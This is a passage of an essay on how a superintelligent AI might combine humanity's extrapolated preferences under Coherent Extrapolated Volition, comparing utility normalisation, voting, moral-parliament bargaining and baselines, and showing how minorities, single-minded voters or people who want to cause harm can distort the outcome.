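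It is also doubtful that each person has just one ideal adviser. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which someone could compare all their possible lives. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that the adviser must understand those lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. But fully taking in what it is like to be a monk and what it is like to be a soldier may each change a person, and the changes may depend on how the person takes them in. There may be no neutral version of the person who can judge between the results.

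David Sobel made a related argument in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). For some members of an Amish community, part of the experience of living there is not knowing much about the alternatives, so an adviser who knows them all cannot experience that life as they do. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to far better lives might regard the ordinary person's life as we would regard living with severe brain damage, and recommend death. Such an adviser would be better informed than the person it advised but still a poor judge of what was good for them.

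If there are several defensible ways to idealise a person, a narrow majority may depend on which one the designers choose. Suppose that two of the 51 people who prefer A under one method would prefer C under another. A then wins by 51 votes to 49 under the first method and C wins by the same margin under the second, even though the voters and the facts are the same.

One proposed solution is to simulate many versions of each person and let them vote and trade with one another, but this needs an aggregation rule for each individual before the AI can apply one to humanity. Another is to let the actual person choose among the advisers' recommendations, but this returns the decision to somebody who lacks the information the advisers were meant to supply.

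### Choosing whom to count

If people do not converge, designers might extrapolate only those who would. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post from an online forum, suggests winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. It argues that scanning their brains would be far easier than scanning seven billion, and that the AI would be more likely to find something they agree on because they are relatively alike. It adds that they would probably be more decent than the average person. The post calls disenfranchising everybody else "a drop in the ocean" compared with the happiness and suffering at stake, and notes that the laureates might later extend the process to all humanity.

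A reader replied that Nobel laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to give everyone. There is little reason to think great scientists have unusually good characters. The post concedes that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

Yudkowsky says that programmers who define wisdom themselves and then look for people who have it are "taking over the world by proxy". He would not want al-Qaeda's programmers to pick the wise, so he thinks he should not do it either. He also asks why the AI should not extrapolate everyone, if even humanity's best people are not good enough without further extrapolation. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* answers that one can judge al-Qaeda's candidates to be worse than humanity as a whole and Nobel laureates to be better. However, al-Qaeda's programmers could make the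 same argument for their own candidates and against the laureates.

Agreement is also worthless as evidence if the designers get it by choosing whose preferences to count. In the running example, an AI would find unanimous support for A if it counted only the 51, or for C if it counted only the 49. Even if the designers left out only three of the 51, for reasons that sounded respectable, C would beat A by 49 votes to 48.

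Yudkowsky allows a limited search for a version of the question that humanity can answer. The AI might vary how far it extrapolates people, provided that it tries few alternatives, looks only for coherence and does not force agreement where none exists. If a check fails, he would consider extrapolating a different population, but he suggests allowing the programmers only about three attempts in all. He equates this with 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three possibilities takes about 1.6 yes-or-no decisions. Programmers who could decide separately whether to count each of the 100 people would have 100 bits.

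## Counting how strongly people prefer something

After designers decide whom to count, they must also decide how much weight to give each person's preference. Ballots don't record how strongly people prefer something, and Yudkowsky never intended CEV to work by ballot. In 2004 he wrote that coherence, his term for the kind of agreement an AI may act on, "is not a simple question of a majority vote".

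### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's essay describes several ways an extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action. One is spread, which means unpredictability. Fred's volition is spread if he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee. Another is muddle, which means self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one.

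Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to Fred as he is now. It is short if he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, medium if he would need a long education before agreeing, and long if he would find the wish incomprehensible.

Agreement carries the most weight when people's wishes are free of spread and muddle and rest on strong emotions or a settled philosophy. Active disagreement reduces that weight, but muddled opposition reduces it less. Yudkowsky remarks that 60% of humanity might not prevail over 10% if the 60% were muddled and cared little, while the 10% cared a great deal and were clear about what they wanted. He gives no formula and calls the quantities ad hoc, but if influence were the number of people multiplied by how strongly they care, each member of the 10% would have to care six times as much as each member of the 60% to cancel them out.

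These discounts protect a minority against a majority that is confused or lukewarm, but they would do little against a majority that had thought carefully about persecuting people and firmly wanted to do so.

### Blocking and acting

Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an outcome than to bring one about. Modest agreement is enough to rule out a single bad outcome, because nearly everything else stays open, but steering humanity into one particular future needs far more agreement because it rules out nearly all the others. As distance and spread increase, they also weaken a call to act faster than they weaken a warning. Suppose people's unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone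 from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

In the running example, the clear and strong objections of the 49 would probably block A in the severe case, leaving the AI free to choose B or C. The mild case is less certain because Yudkowsky does not say how strong an objection has to be. Blocking is also a form of action, since an AI that guards cheesecakes acts against anyone who wants to destroy them. If the AI blocked A, then C, then halting, it would in effect choose B, so it would have to consider how few options its combined vetoes leave open.

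Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted these rules to "auxiliary dynamics", optional features that humanity's extrapolated volition might add for itself. He would put them in the starting design only if they did not obstruct later changes. He worried that if every large change needed broad agreement, people might never escape a poor first design, and that a requirement to compromise would be especially hard to remove because people would have to compromise on removing it. He also thought that auxiliary rules in general made the engineering harder and might rest on wrong guesses. He preferred to let a sufficiently strong win rewrite the starting design entirely.

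That change leaves a minority vulnerable where it most needs protection. A determined 10% could block a half-hearted majority on an ordinary question, but a majority that cared enough could abolish the rule that gave the 10% its influence.

### Adding up utilities

A more formal way to count strength is to represent each person's preferences with numbers, put the numbers on a common scale and add them. Economists call these numbers utilities and derive them from choices between gambles. Each of the 51 values halting at 0, B at 9 and A at 10. She is therefore indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of halting.

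Anyone whose preferences about gambles meet the consistency conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern has utilities of this kind. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains one of these conditions, independence: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better.

The economist John Harsanyi published the main argument for adding in 1955. His aggregation theorem, which d’Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, restate, concerns a group of people and a moral observer who all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. The observer's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

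W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c

If the observer must also share every unanimous preference, none of the weights needs to be negative.

An AI can take the observer's place. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that a friendly AI should normalise people's utilities and add them, because any other method can lead it to choose something bad for everyone.

Suppose outcome X gives one person 10 and another person nothing, Y does the reverse, and Z gives each of them 4. An AI that scores each outcome by how well the worse-off person does gives X and Y a score of 0 and Z a score of 4. If it judges gambles by their expected score, a coin toss between X and Y also scores 0, so it chooses Z. Yet both people would prefer the coin toss, which has an expected value of 5 for each of them. Adding the two people's values gets this right, because the toss totals 10 and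 Z totals 8.

The AI could instead favour the toss because it gives both people an equal chance. But it would then rank a toss between X and Y above either outcome while ranking X and Y equally, which violates independence. People who value equal chances for their own sake, as Taurek did, can accept the theorem's mathematics and still deny that an AI ought to satisfy independence.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's results were "representation theorems" with little ethical import, because utilities derived from gambles need not measure how well off anyone is. A cautious person and a bold one might benefit equally from B but accept different gambles to get it. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) replies to Sen by starting from an independent utilitarian ranking, which ranks risk-free options by the sum of people's utilities. It shows that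 any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate social states by a weighted version of that sum. This makes the theorem more relevant to utilitarianism, but the weights can still be unequal.

The theorem also assumes that everyone can compare every pair of options, which a person with a muddled volition may not be able to do. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to people who can't. Each person then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and society's preferences may be incomplete too. An AI that followed this version might be unable to rank some of its options.

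In the running example, B has the highest total in both cases, so adding with equal weights picks B, even without a constitutional limit.

But the sum protects the 49 only while their losses are large enough. If each of the 51 gained 113 points from A instead of 10, the sum would favour persecution. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for someone whose gains are large enough to outweigh everyone else's interests. A big enough majority can have the same effect without unusually strong preferences. With the original points, if 91 people gained from A and 9 suffered, A would beat halting by 10 points, and the AI would spare the 9 only because B was available.

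### Putting people on a common scale

Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor people's utilities determine what the weights should be. Each person's unit of utility is arbitrary, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If all the figures for the 49 were multiplied by 1,000, they would still describe the same choices between gambles, but C's total would be larger than B's.

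Rough comparisons may sometimes be enough. Suppose the AI multiplied the 49's gains and losses by some number w. B would have the highest total for any w between about 0.01 and 3.6 in the severe case, and between about 0.12 and 3.6 in the mild case. The AI could therefore misjudge quite badly how the groups compare and still choose B.

Where rough comparisons are unavailable, designers might set each person's scale from that person's own preferences. Range normalisation gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst outcomes. Variance normalisation gives everyone the same variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge such methods by whether they give everyone an equal say, and tentatively favour variance normalisation. They write mainly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but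 think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

Giving everyone an equal say can conflict with counting how strongly they prefer something. Suppose the AI applies range normalisation to the four options in the severe case. Each of the 51 gives halting a score of 0 and A a score of 1. Each of the 49 gives A a score of 0 and C a score of 1, which puts halting at 100/110, or about 0.91. B still wins, with a total of 94. But A's total is 51 and halting's is only 44.5, so if B and C became unavailable, the AI would persecute 49 people instead of halting. Variance normalisation also puts A ahead of halting, even though halting was better by 4,390 points on the original scale.

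Whether this is a mistake depends on what normalisation is for. The running example assumes that a point is the same amount of benefit or harm for everyone, so normalising discards the fact that the 49 have more at stake. If there is no fact about whether one person's preference is stronger than another's, normalising loses no information about this. Some people might accept that such facts exist and still normalise, because they think it unfair for anyone to gain influence by having very strong preferences.

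The AI could also reset everyone's scale for each new choice. If the only options were A and halting, they would then be equally far apart on every person's scale, and the sum would match a majority vote. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a scale set across all the choices that might arise. Resetting the scale can produce cycles, and it treats trivial and grave choices as equally important to everyone.

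They reject range normalisation because of cases such as Sophie's. Sophie gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives, and 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes this lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. Among people, the same method would favour those who sort everything into acceptable and unacceptable over those who can imagine outcomes far better and worse than the ones available.

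### A voter who wants only one thing

Variance normalisation has a worse problem when used to set the goal of a powerful AI. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others. Cederborg argues that Bob would outvote billions of ordinary people, even if they considered his option the worst possible outcome. Cederborg gives no numbers for this argument, but they are easy to calculate from the definitions.

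Suppose there are N options with equal weight, and Bob gives his favourite a utility of 1 and the rest 0. His average utility is 1/N and his variance is (N − 1)/N². To bring the variance to 1, the AI multiplies his utilities by N/√(N − 1), which puts his favourite about √N above every other option when N is large.

Suppose an ordinary person likes half the options equally and dislikes the other half equally. With a variance of 1, her utilities are +1 and −1, so she can lose at most 2. If P people like her oppose Bob, he wins once √N exceeds 2P, which means N exceeds 4P². For eight billion people, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options.

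A superintelligence would have far more options than that. What matters to Bob is which successor the AI builds, and Cederborg describes successors in which each person has a delegate with between 0 and 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs. If a person were weighing 100 possible actions, a single-minded moral theory would have a peak of only about 10.

The result depends on how unusual Bob is. Someone who is satisfied by only one option in every billion, and equally by each of those, gets a peak of about 31,600. That is enough to outvote nearly 16,000 opponents who each lose 2, but not eight billion of them. If another person as single-minded as Bob wanted a different option, their peaks would be equal and everybody else would break the tie, but only between those two favourites.

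Ordinary people could each lose more than 2 if Bob wanted something exceptionally bad for them. If only one option in a million was that bad, each of them would lose about 1,000, and there would have to be about 6.4 × 10²⁵ options for Bob to outweigh them. Cederborg replies that terrible outcomes are not rare enough to prevent this, because a world in which huge numbers of people suffer has countless slight variations that are almost as bad, whereas Bob cares about only one exact option.

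The equal weighting of options also affects Bob's peak. Designers could lower it by putting more weight on the option he wants. But the weights must add up to 1, so at most 1,000 options can each have a weight of one thousandth or more, and somebody as single-minded as Bob might want an option with less weight than that.

Some other ways of setting the scale make Bob even more powerful or remove his advantage. The table assumes that each of the eight billion opponents likes half the options equally and dislikes the other half, which includes Bob's favourite, equally.

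| Quantity made equal for everyone | Size of Bob's peak | Loss to each opponent | Options Bob needs to win |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Range | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Distance from average to best | About 1 | 2 | No number is enough |
| Variance | About √N | 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average difference between two options | About N/2 | 2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average distance from the median | N | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

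Using the distance from average to best stops Bob but gives power to someone with the opposite preferences. Suppose Carol hates one option and likes all the rest equally. Her average is almost as high as her best, so the scaling stretches her one dislike to N. With enough options, she can veto the one she hates against everyone else's wishes. This makes blocking much easier than acting, as Yudkowsky wanted, but it also lets one person block an option for a trivial reason.

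Range normalisation gives neither Bob nor Carol this power. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong describes joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he is more favourable to range than they are, partly because duplicate options do not affect it. Suppose Bob faces 100 options and dislikes 99 of them, which gives him a peak of about 10 under variance normalisation. If the AI divides each of those 99 into 100 versions that differ only in the colour of some ink, his peak rises to about 99, even though nothing that anyone cares about has changed.

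A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests scaling people's preferences so that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. The commenter acknowledges that this could give strange results for anyone who hardly cares about dollars, and proposes a broad basket of resources instead. Bob might still be a problem, because if extra resources are almost worthless to him, equalising their value would magnify everything else he wants.

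### Averaging the preferences of two groups

A minority can also get less than its share of influence when nobody has unusual preferences. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2017) used data from the Moral Machine, an online platform that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data covered more than 18 million choices between pairs of outcomes, made by about 1.3 million people. The paper's method estimates how much weight each person gives to features of a dilemma, such as who would die, and averages these weights across the population.

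*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this averaging in a model with two groups of different sizes, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. Even if everyone reports their preferences honestly, the minority in this model wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

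A simplified version with two features shows why. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of the same length, and we assume the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions. The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, and the minority's share of wins depends on how far the average turns from the majority's arrow towards the minority's. If the groups have 80 and 20 people and their arrows are at right angles, the average turns 14 of the 90 degrees, so the minority wins about 16% of disputes. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it wins about 6%. If the groups want exact opposites, the minority's arrow shortens the average without turning it, so the majority wins every dispute.

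Honest averaging therefore usually gives a minority more than majority rule does, but lying can remove this benefit. Feffer and colleagues looked for equilibria in which each group sticks to one report and neither can do better by changing it. These don't always exist, but when one does, the majority wins every dispute. In the example with 80 people, 20 people and arrows at right angles, the majority can report an arrow tilted about 14.5 degrees from its true direction, away from the minority's arrow. The average then points exactly where the majority wants it, and the minority cannot pull it back. The majority can cancel any report from the minority because the smaller group has less pull on the average.

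If an AI read preferences directly from people's brains, people couldn't misreport them, but they could still try to change them beforehand. Under variance normalisation, somebody who trained himself to care about a single outcome would gain as much influence as Bob, unless extrapolation undid the training.

Feffer and colleagues also discuss taking the median of people's weights or following one person chosen at random. If there are two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights, the median on every feature is the majority's weight, so the minority never wins. Following a randomly chosen person gives each group a chance of winning equal to its share of the population, and nobody gains by lying about their favourite. But in the severe case this is almost a coin toss between A and C, and both groups would do better by agreeing on B before the draw.

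## Bargaining between groups and what follows if they fail to agree

In the severe case, following one randomly chosen person would give A a 51% chance and C a 49% chance. Each of the 51 would expect 0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 2, or 6.08 points, and each of the 49 would expect 0.51 × (−100) + 0.49 × 10, or −46.1 points. Under B, each of the 51 would get 9 points for certain, and each of the 49 would get 8. Designers could use that difference to encourage compromise by having people negotiate while expecting a draw that never takes place.

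### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested a bargaining procedure for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain and then vote. They act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins.

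Because the delegates falsely believe that 10% of the votes gives a 10% chance of winning, a majority can't ignore everyone else. The votes are actually counted in the ordinary way, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw. Bostrom imagines someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly let her live for herself, but it might have her donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival, the cause the utilitarian delegates care about most.

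Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea further. In their example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60 firmly oppose the pie, and 10 of them object just as firmly to the clams. Only those 10 insist on the curry, but nobody strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because most delegates would rather settle for it than risk a random draw that might produce something they abhor.

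The method differs from random dictator, in which a randomly chosen voter gets her way, because the delegates bargain first, so most ballots may already name a compromise. But random dictator is still the baseline for the bargaining, because the delegates expect it if they fail to agree.

Yudkowsky applied Bostrom's model to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. This makes the delegates' ignorance of how votes are counted harder to justify. Newberry and Ord can stipulate it because their parliament exists only in one person's imagination. CEV is supposed to consult people who know everything the AI knows, including how it counts votes, so designers would have to keep that one fact from the delegates.

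### How a few people could protect animals

On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses the parliament to explain why animal-rights activists need not seize control of CEV to protect animals. A theory that gives great weight to one decision can use most of its limited influence on it, and he thinks a small group of people could do the same. He doubts that most of humanity would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone. Even a small part of the population that strongly opposed it should therefore be able to prevent it.

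Suppose that 5 people in 100 are activists. The other 95 value a future with animal farming at 10, a similar future without it at 9.9, and the activists' favourite future, which gives most resources to animal sanctuaries, at 0. The activists value these futures at 0, 8 and 10. If the groups make no deal, a draw gives the majority's favourite future a 95% chance and the activists' favourite a 5% chance, so each member of the majority expects 9.5 and each activist expects 0.5. If they agree on the future without farming, each member of the majority gets 9.9 and each activist gets 8, so both groups do better.

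The activists' influence comes from their 5% chance of winning the draw. Their strong feelings determine what they ask for in return for giving up that chance, but do not give them extra votes. If each of the others lost a whole point by giving up farming, they would prefer the draw, and the activists would have to offer them something more.

People can trade influence in this way only if the AI decides several matters together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give an example with two equally probable moral theories and two decisions. One theory gives most weight to whether a donation goes towards preventing human extinction or helping homeless people, and the other to whether to kill one person or let two die. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, a coin toss settles each one, and each theory gets 0 on average.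 If they bargain over both at once, each decision can follow the theory that gives it more weight, and each theory gets 9.

Newberry and Ord think that deciding everything at once would be far too complicated for a person. A superintelligence might manage it, but people would then be bargaining over the whole future while expecting a single draw to decide it.

In Yudkowsky's example, a helper who can bring only one kind of juice for two people also resorts to chance, but only after ruling out anything poisonous. The parliament has no such step before delegates are asked to imagine a random draw.

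### Why wanting to do harm is an advantage

Cederborg's objection concerns people whose favourite outcome is terrible for everybody else. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he imagines Bill, who believes that every other human being deserves to suffer. Other people's delegates think Bill's vote has some chance of deciding the outcome, so they will offer him concessions to vote for something else. The worse the harm he wants to cause, the more he can ask for in return.

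The animal example shows how large the difference can be. The peaceful activists could get each of the others to give up at most half a point, because the draw lowers the others' expected result only from 10 to 9.5. Suppose instead that the same number of activists, perhaps caring no more about animals, wanted to punish everyone who had eaten meat, which would leave each of them at −100 points. The others would then expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, and would each give up as much as 5.5 points to avoid the draw.

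Yudkowsky illustrates the objection with a group that makes up 1% of the population and wants to create hell for everyone else. If hell is worth −100 to each of the others and the future they want is worth +1, the draw's expected value to each of them is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. A future in which they gained nothing would be worth 0, so they would give up virtually all their gains to avoid the draw. The 1% could demand control over how the AI uses all resources in exchange for doing no harm.

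A smaller group needs a worse threat to have the same power. One person in a thousand could demand everything if the harm were about 1,000 times the benefit, and one person in eight billion could do so if it were about eight billion times the benefit. Perhaps nobody would still want such things after careful reflection. People might also change so that their greatest possible happiness matched their greatest possible suffering. If harm and benefit were both 1, the 1% could demand only about 2% of the others' gains. Both possibilities reduce the danger, but the parliament would still give the largest advantage to whoever wanted to do the most harm.

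Telling delegates to ignore threats would not help, because Yudkowsky's 1% are not bluffing. They would sincerely prefer hell for everyone else, and their delegates would vote for it if no deal were available. The others make concessions to avoid what they believe is a real risk. In Bostrom's design the risk is not real, because the option with the most votes always wins and 1% of the votes could never beat the rest. The false belief behind these concessions is the same one that protects minorities from majorities.

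The objection would also apply to moral theories if one of them called for outcomes that were as bad as possible by another's standards. But Cederborg says it would be very surprising to find two such theories among those that a person takes seriously, whereas some people in a population of billions are sure to want to hurt others. Newberry and Ord argue that a theory cannot gain influence over the parliament merely by treating more decisions as high-stakes, because its probability alone determines how many delegates it has. Applied to people, this rule prevents someone from gaining votes by caring enormously about getting his own way, but it doesn't protect everyone else if his way would be disastrous for them.

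In a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that the objection is "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the baseline, at least if most people can lose far more than they can gain. He does not name another baseline, reject bargaining between delegates, or abandon CEV as an ideal. But he says that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that it was probably never a good thing for humans of present intelligence to try to implement.

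### Nash bargaining

The 1% could demand as much as everyone else would concede to avoid the draw, but the two sides might settle on much less. Bostrom calls his model "a bit under-determined", and it has no rule for how delegates should divide the gains from a deal.

The standard answer in economics is the Nash bargaining solution. The AI considers only options that leave nobody below the baseline. For each option, it multiplies together the two sides' gains over their baselines, then picks the option with the largest product. If two sides share 10 points and would get nothing without a deal, an equal split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a split of 9 and 1 gives only 9.

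When the sides differ in size, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version raises each side's gain to a power equal to its weight. With populations, the weight could be a group's share of the people. The AI would then look for the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is what each member of a group gets from an option, d is what they get at the baseline and p is the group's share. Splitting one group into two identical smaller ones changes nothing, because their powers add up to the original one.

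Nash bargaining does not need a common scale. Multiplying all the figures for the 49 by 1,000 would multiply every product in the plain version by 1,000, so the AI would choose the same option. But for the same reason, Nash bargaining cannot account for one group having far more at stake than another.

Bargaining can also violate independence, one of the conditions in Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities. For example, it may rank two options equally but rank a coin toss between them above both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that for moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse than at least one method based on adding, though they do not think the matter is clear-cut.

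Nash bargaining would reduce what Yudkowsky's 1% could get, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the two sides are dividing a fixed pool of resources, and each ordinary person's benefit runs from 0 to 1 in proportion to their side's share. The 1% value their own share in the same way and would be as satisfied with the whole pool as with carrying out the harm.

| Harm the 1% would do to each other person | Others' expected result from the draw | Most the 1% could demand | Share the 1% get under Nash bargaining |
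|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | Everything | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | Everything | Everything |

With Yudkowsky's figures, the 1% would get twice their proportional share instead of the whole future. But the advantage grows with the harm. At 10,000 points, the others would accept a loss of 99 points each to avoid the draw. Cederborg's fanatics could therefore insist on a lesser punishment for heretics in exchange for giving up the worst one. The only limit on the worst punishment is what a superintelligence could devise.

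### Three baselines for the 51 and the 49

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so whoever uses the bargaining method has to choose a baseline. The designers of a sovereign AI similarly decide what it does if people fail to agree. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay about people and groups whose parts want different things, suggests that specifying a good bargaining process may be "the hard core of the problem, just renamed".

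The table shows what three baselines would mean in the severe case. It covers only pure options, which the AI chooses outright rather than by lottery.

| Baseline | Each of the 51 gets | Each of the 49 gets | Result with every option available | Result without B |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Random dictator | 6.08 | −46.1 | B | No deal |
| Certain win for the majority | 10 | −100 | A | A |
| Halting | 0 | 0 | B | C |

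If the majority is certain to win, the 51 already expect their favourite outcome. The 49 would give up almost anything to avoid A, but they have nothing to offer, because the AI can give the 51 whatever they want without anyone else's help. Cederborg points out that removing chance from the parliament brings back the problem of solid majorities.

With a random dictator as the baseline, B is the only pure option that leaves both groups better off than the draw. But the 51 could threaten to hold out for more, because even a coin toss between A and B would be worth −46 to each of the 49, slightly better than the −46.1 they expect from the draw. With halting as the baseline, the 49 would refuse any lottery between A and B that gave A more than about a 7% chance.

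If B were unavailable, a random dictator would not protect the 49. No lottery over the remaining options would be better for both groups than the random dictator, so the 51 would vote for A and the 49 for C. The delegates would expect C to have a 49% chance of being chosen. But Bostrom's parliament always chooses the option with the most votes, so the AI would choose A.

The result is different if the AI halts when the groups fail to agree. Each of the 49 would lose 100 points under A compared with halting, so a deal could include A only if the 49 accepted some risk of it. With all the options available, the Nash product is 9 × 8 = 72 for B and 2 × 10 = 20 for C, so the AI would choose B. Without B, both groups would still prefer C to halting, and the AI would choose C.

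Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a baseline at which each side gets the worst result that any available option would give it. If A and C were the only options, weighted Nash bargaining from this baseline would produce a lottery with a 51% chance of A, the same as a random dictator. Suppose the AI could also choose option D, which gives each of the 51 only 3 points and takes 1,000 from each of the 49. Everyone prefers A to D, but D lowers the baseline for the 49 so far that even A looks like a large gain for them, and Nash bargaining selects A for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out options that are worse for everyone, which would prevent this result, but not if one of the 51 liked D best.

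### What it costs to start from halting

If the AI halts when groups fail to agree, wanting to do harm gives a group no bargaining advantage, since nobody can carry out a harmful wish if the AI does nothing. Yudkowsky's 1% would then get 1% of the pool under Nash bargaining, however much harm they wanted to do. But as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, anyone who stands to gain little from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position, which here means people who would lose little if the AI halted.

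Suppose the 49 already live comfortably, so halting is worth 7.5 to each of them instead of 0, and nothing else changes. B is now only 0.5 better for them than halting, and C is 2.5 better. The Nash product is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 for B and 2 × 2.5 = 5 for C, so the AI chooses C. Each of the 51 loses 7 points compared with B, while each of the 49 gains 2. The 49 get their favourite option because they would live comfortably even without an agreement.

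The advantage can be far larger if halting is dangerous. Suppose a plague will cost 99% of the population 100 points each unless the AI acts, while the other 1% are immune and don't care about anyone else. If every deal needs their consent, weighted Nash bargaining gives the immune group the entire pool. A group of the same size that wanted to inflict a loss of 100 points on everyone else got only 2%, because that loss had a 1% chance of happening under the draw, whereas the plague is certain if the AI halts.

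This group would lose its power if the others could make a deal without it. Its refusal would then no longer lead to a halt, but designers would have to decide whose consent the AI does not need. The problem is worse if each person bargains separately. Among billions of people, somebody might gain nothing from any option, and a single gain of zero makes the Nash product zero. If Cederborg is right that every action makes somebody worse off, no option would even qualify.

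Halting also carries existing inequalities into the negotiation. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a passage in which John Rawls rejects distribution according to people's "threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. Rawls extends this objection to political power, wealth and natural talents, and says that accidents of history should not affect an agreement on a society's basic principles. He would have reason to object to both baselines, because a random dictator gives more to people who would do harm if chosen and halting gives more to people who are already well off.

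People might also try to improve their bargaining position before the AI starts. If one group seized another's land or food, halting would become worse for the victims, who would then accept less in a deal. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor examines a related problem in negotiations where each side chooses a fallback strategy and the two strategies together determine the baseline. A side can then gain by choosing a fallback that hurts the other. Diffractor proposes kinder fallbacks that would make threats less useful, but doesn't claim they solve the problem. To make such seizures less useful, designers could measure gains from people's position before anyone began preparing for the negotiation, if they could agree on when that was.

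## Giving each person a say over what is done to them

In a negotiation, people who want others to leave them alone may have to give something up in return. An alternative is to remove some decisions about a person from the group's control before any voting or bargaining begins. The AI would not have to halt, and it could still combine people's wishes on everything else.

### Filtering preferences before they count

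Since a clever AI could get around limits on its actions, Cederborg would intervene earlier, when the AI decides which human preferences to adopt. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he argues that each person needs meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He considers this necessary but not sufficient for safety. His argument doesn't assume people are selfish, because an AI that wanted to hurt an unselfish person could attack whatever that person cared about.

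*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* turns the condition into a rule for the moral parliament. A preference about a person counts only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. Under this rule, delegates for fanatics can no longer vote to punish heretics, and Yudkowsky's 1% could demand only about 1% of the future instead of all of it.

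In the running example, the filter's effect depends on why the 51 want A. Suppose that A is the same as B except that the AI also persecutes the 49, and that the 51 get their extra point from the persecution. The filter removes the wish to persecute, which leaves the 51 indifferent between A and B, so B wins by 49 votes to none. Suppose instead that the 51 want the land where the 49 grow their food, and do not care what happens to the people living on it. The filter leaves this preference in place because it is about land, so under majority rule the AI still chooses A, and the 49 are not protected from the majority's indifference.

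The exception for well-being also needs care, because an inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls is concerned for their well-being as he understands it. Better information might correct him, but people can disagree about what is good for someone without either side making a factual mistake. Cederborg says any common-sense reading of the rule would remove the fanatics' threat. That seems right for eternal torture, but less extreme cases are harder to judge.

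### What the case of Dave proves

Cederborg's main argument uses Dave, the knuckle-cracker whom everyone else wants the AI to change. Everyone, including Dave, agrees that they all feel equally strongly about the matter and that the group's will is to stop the knuckle-cracking. Nobody has any preference about individual autonomy or about whether the AI should follow the group.

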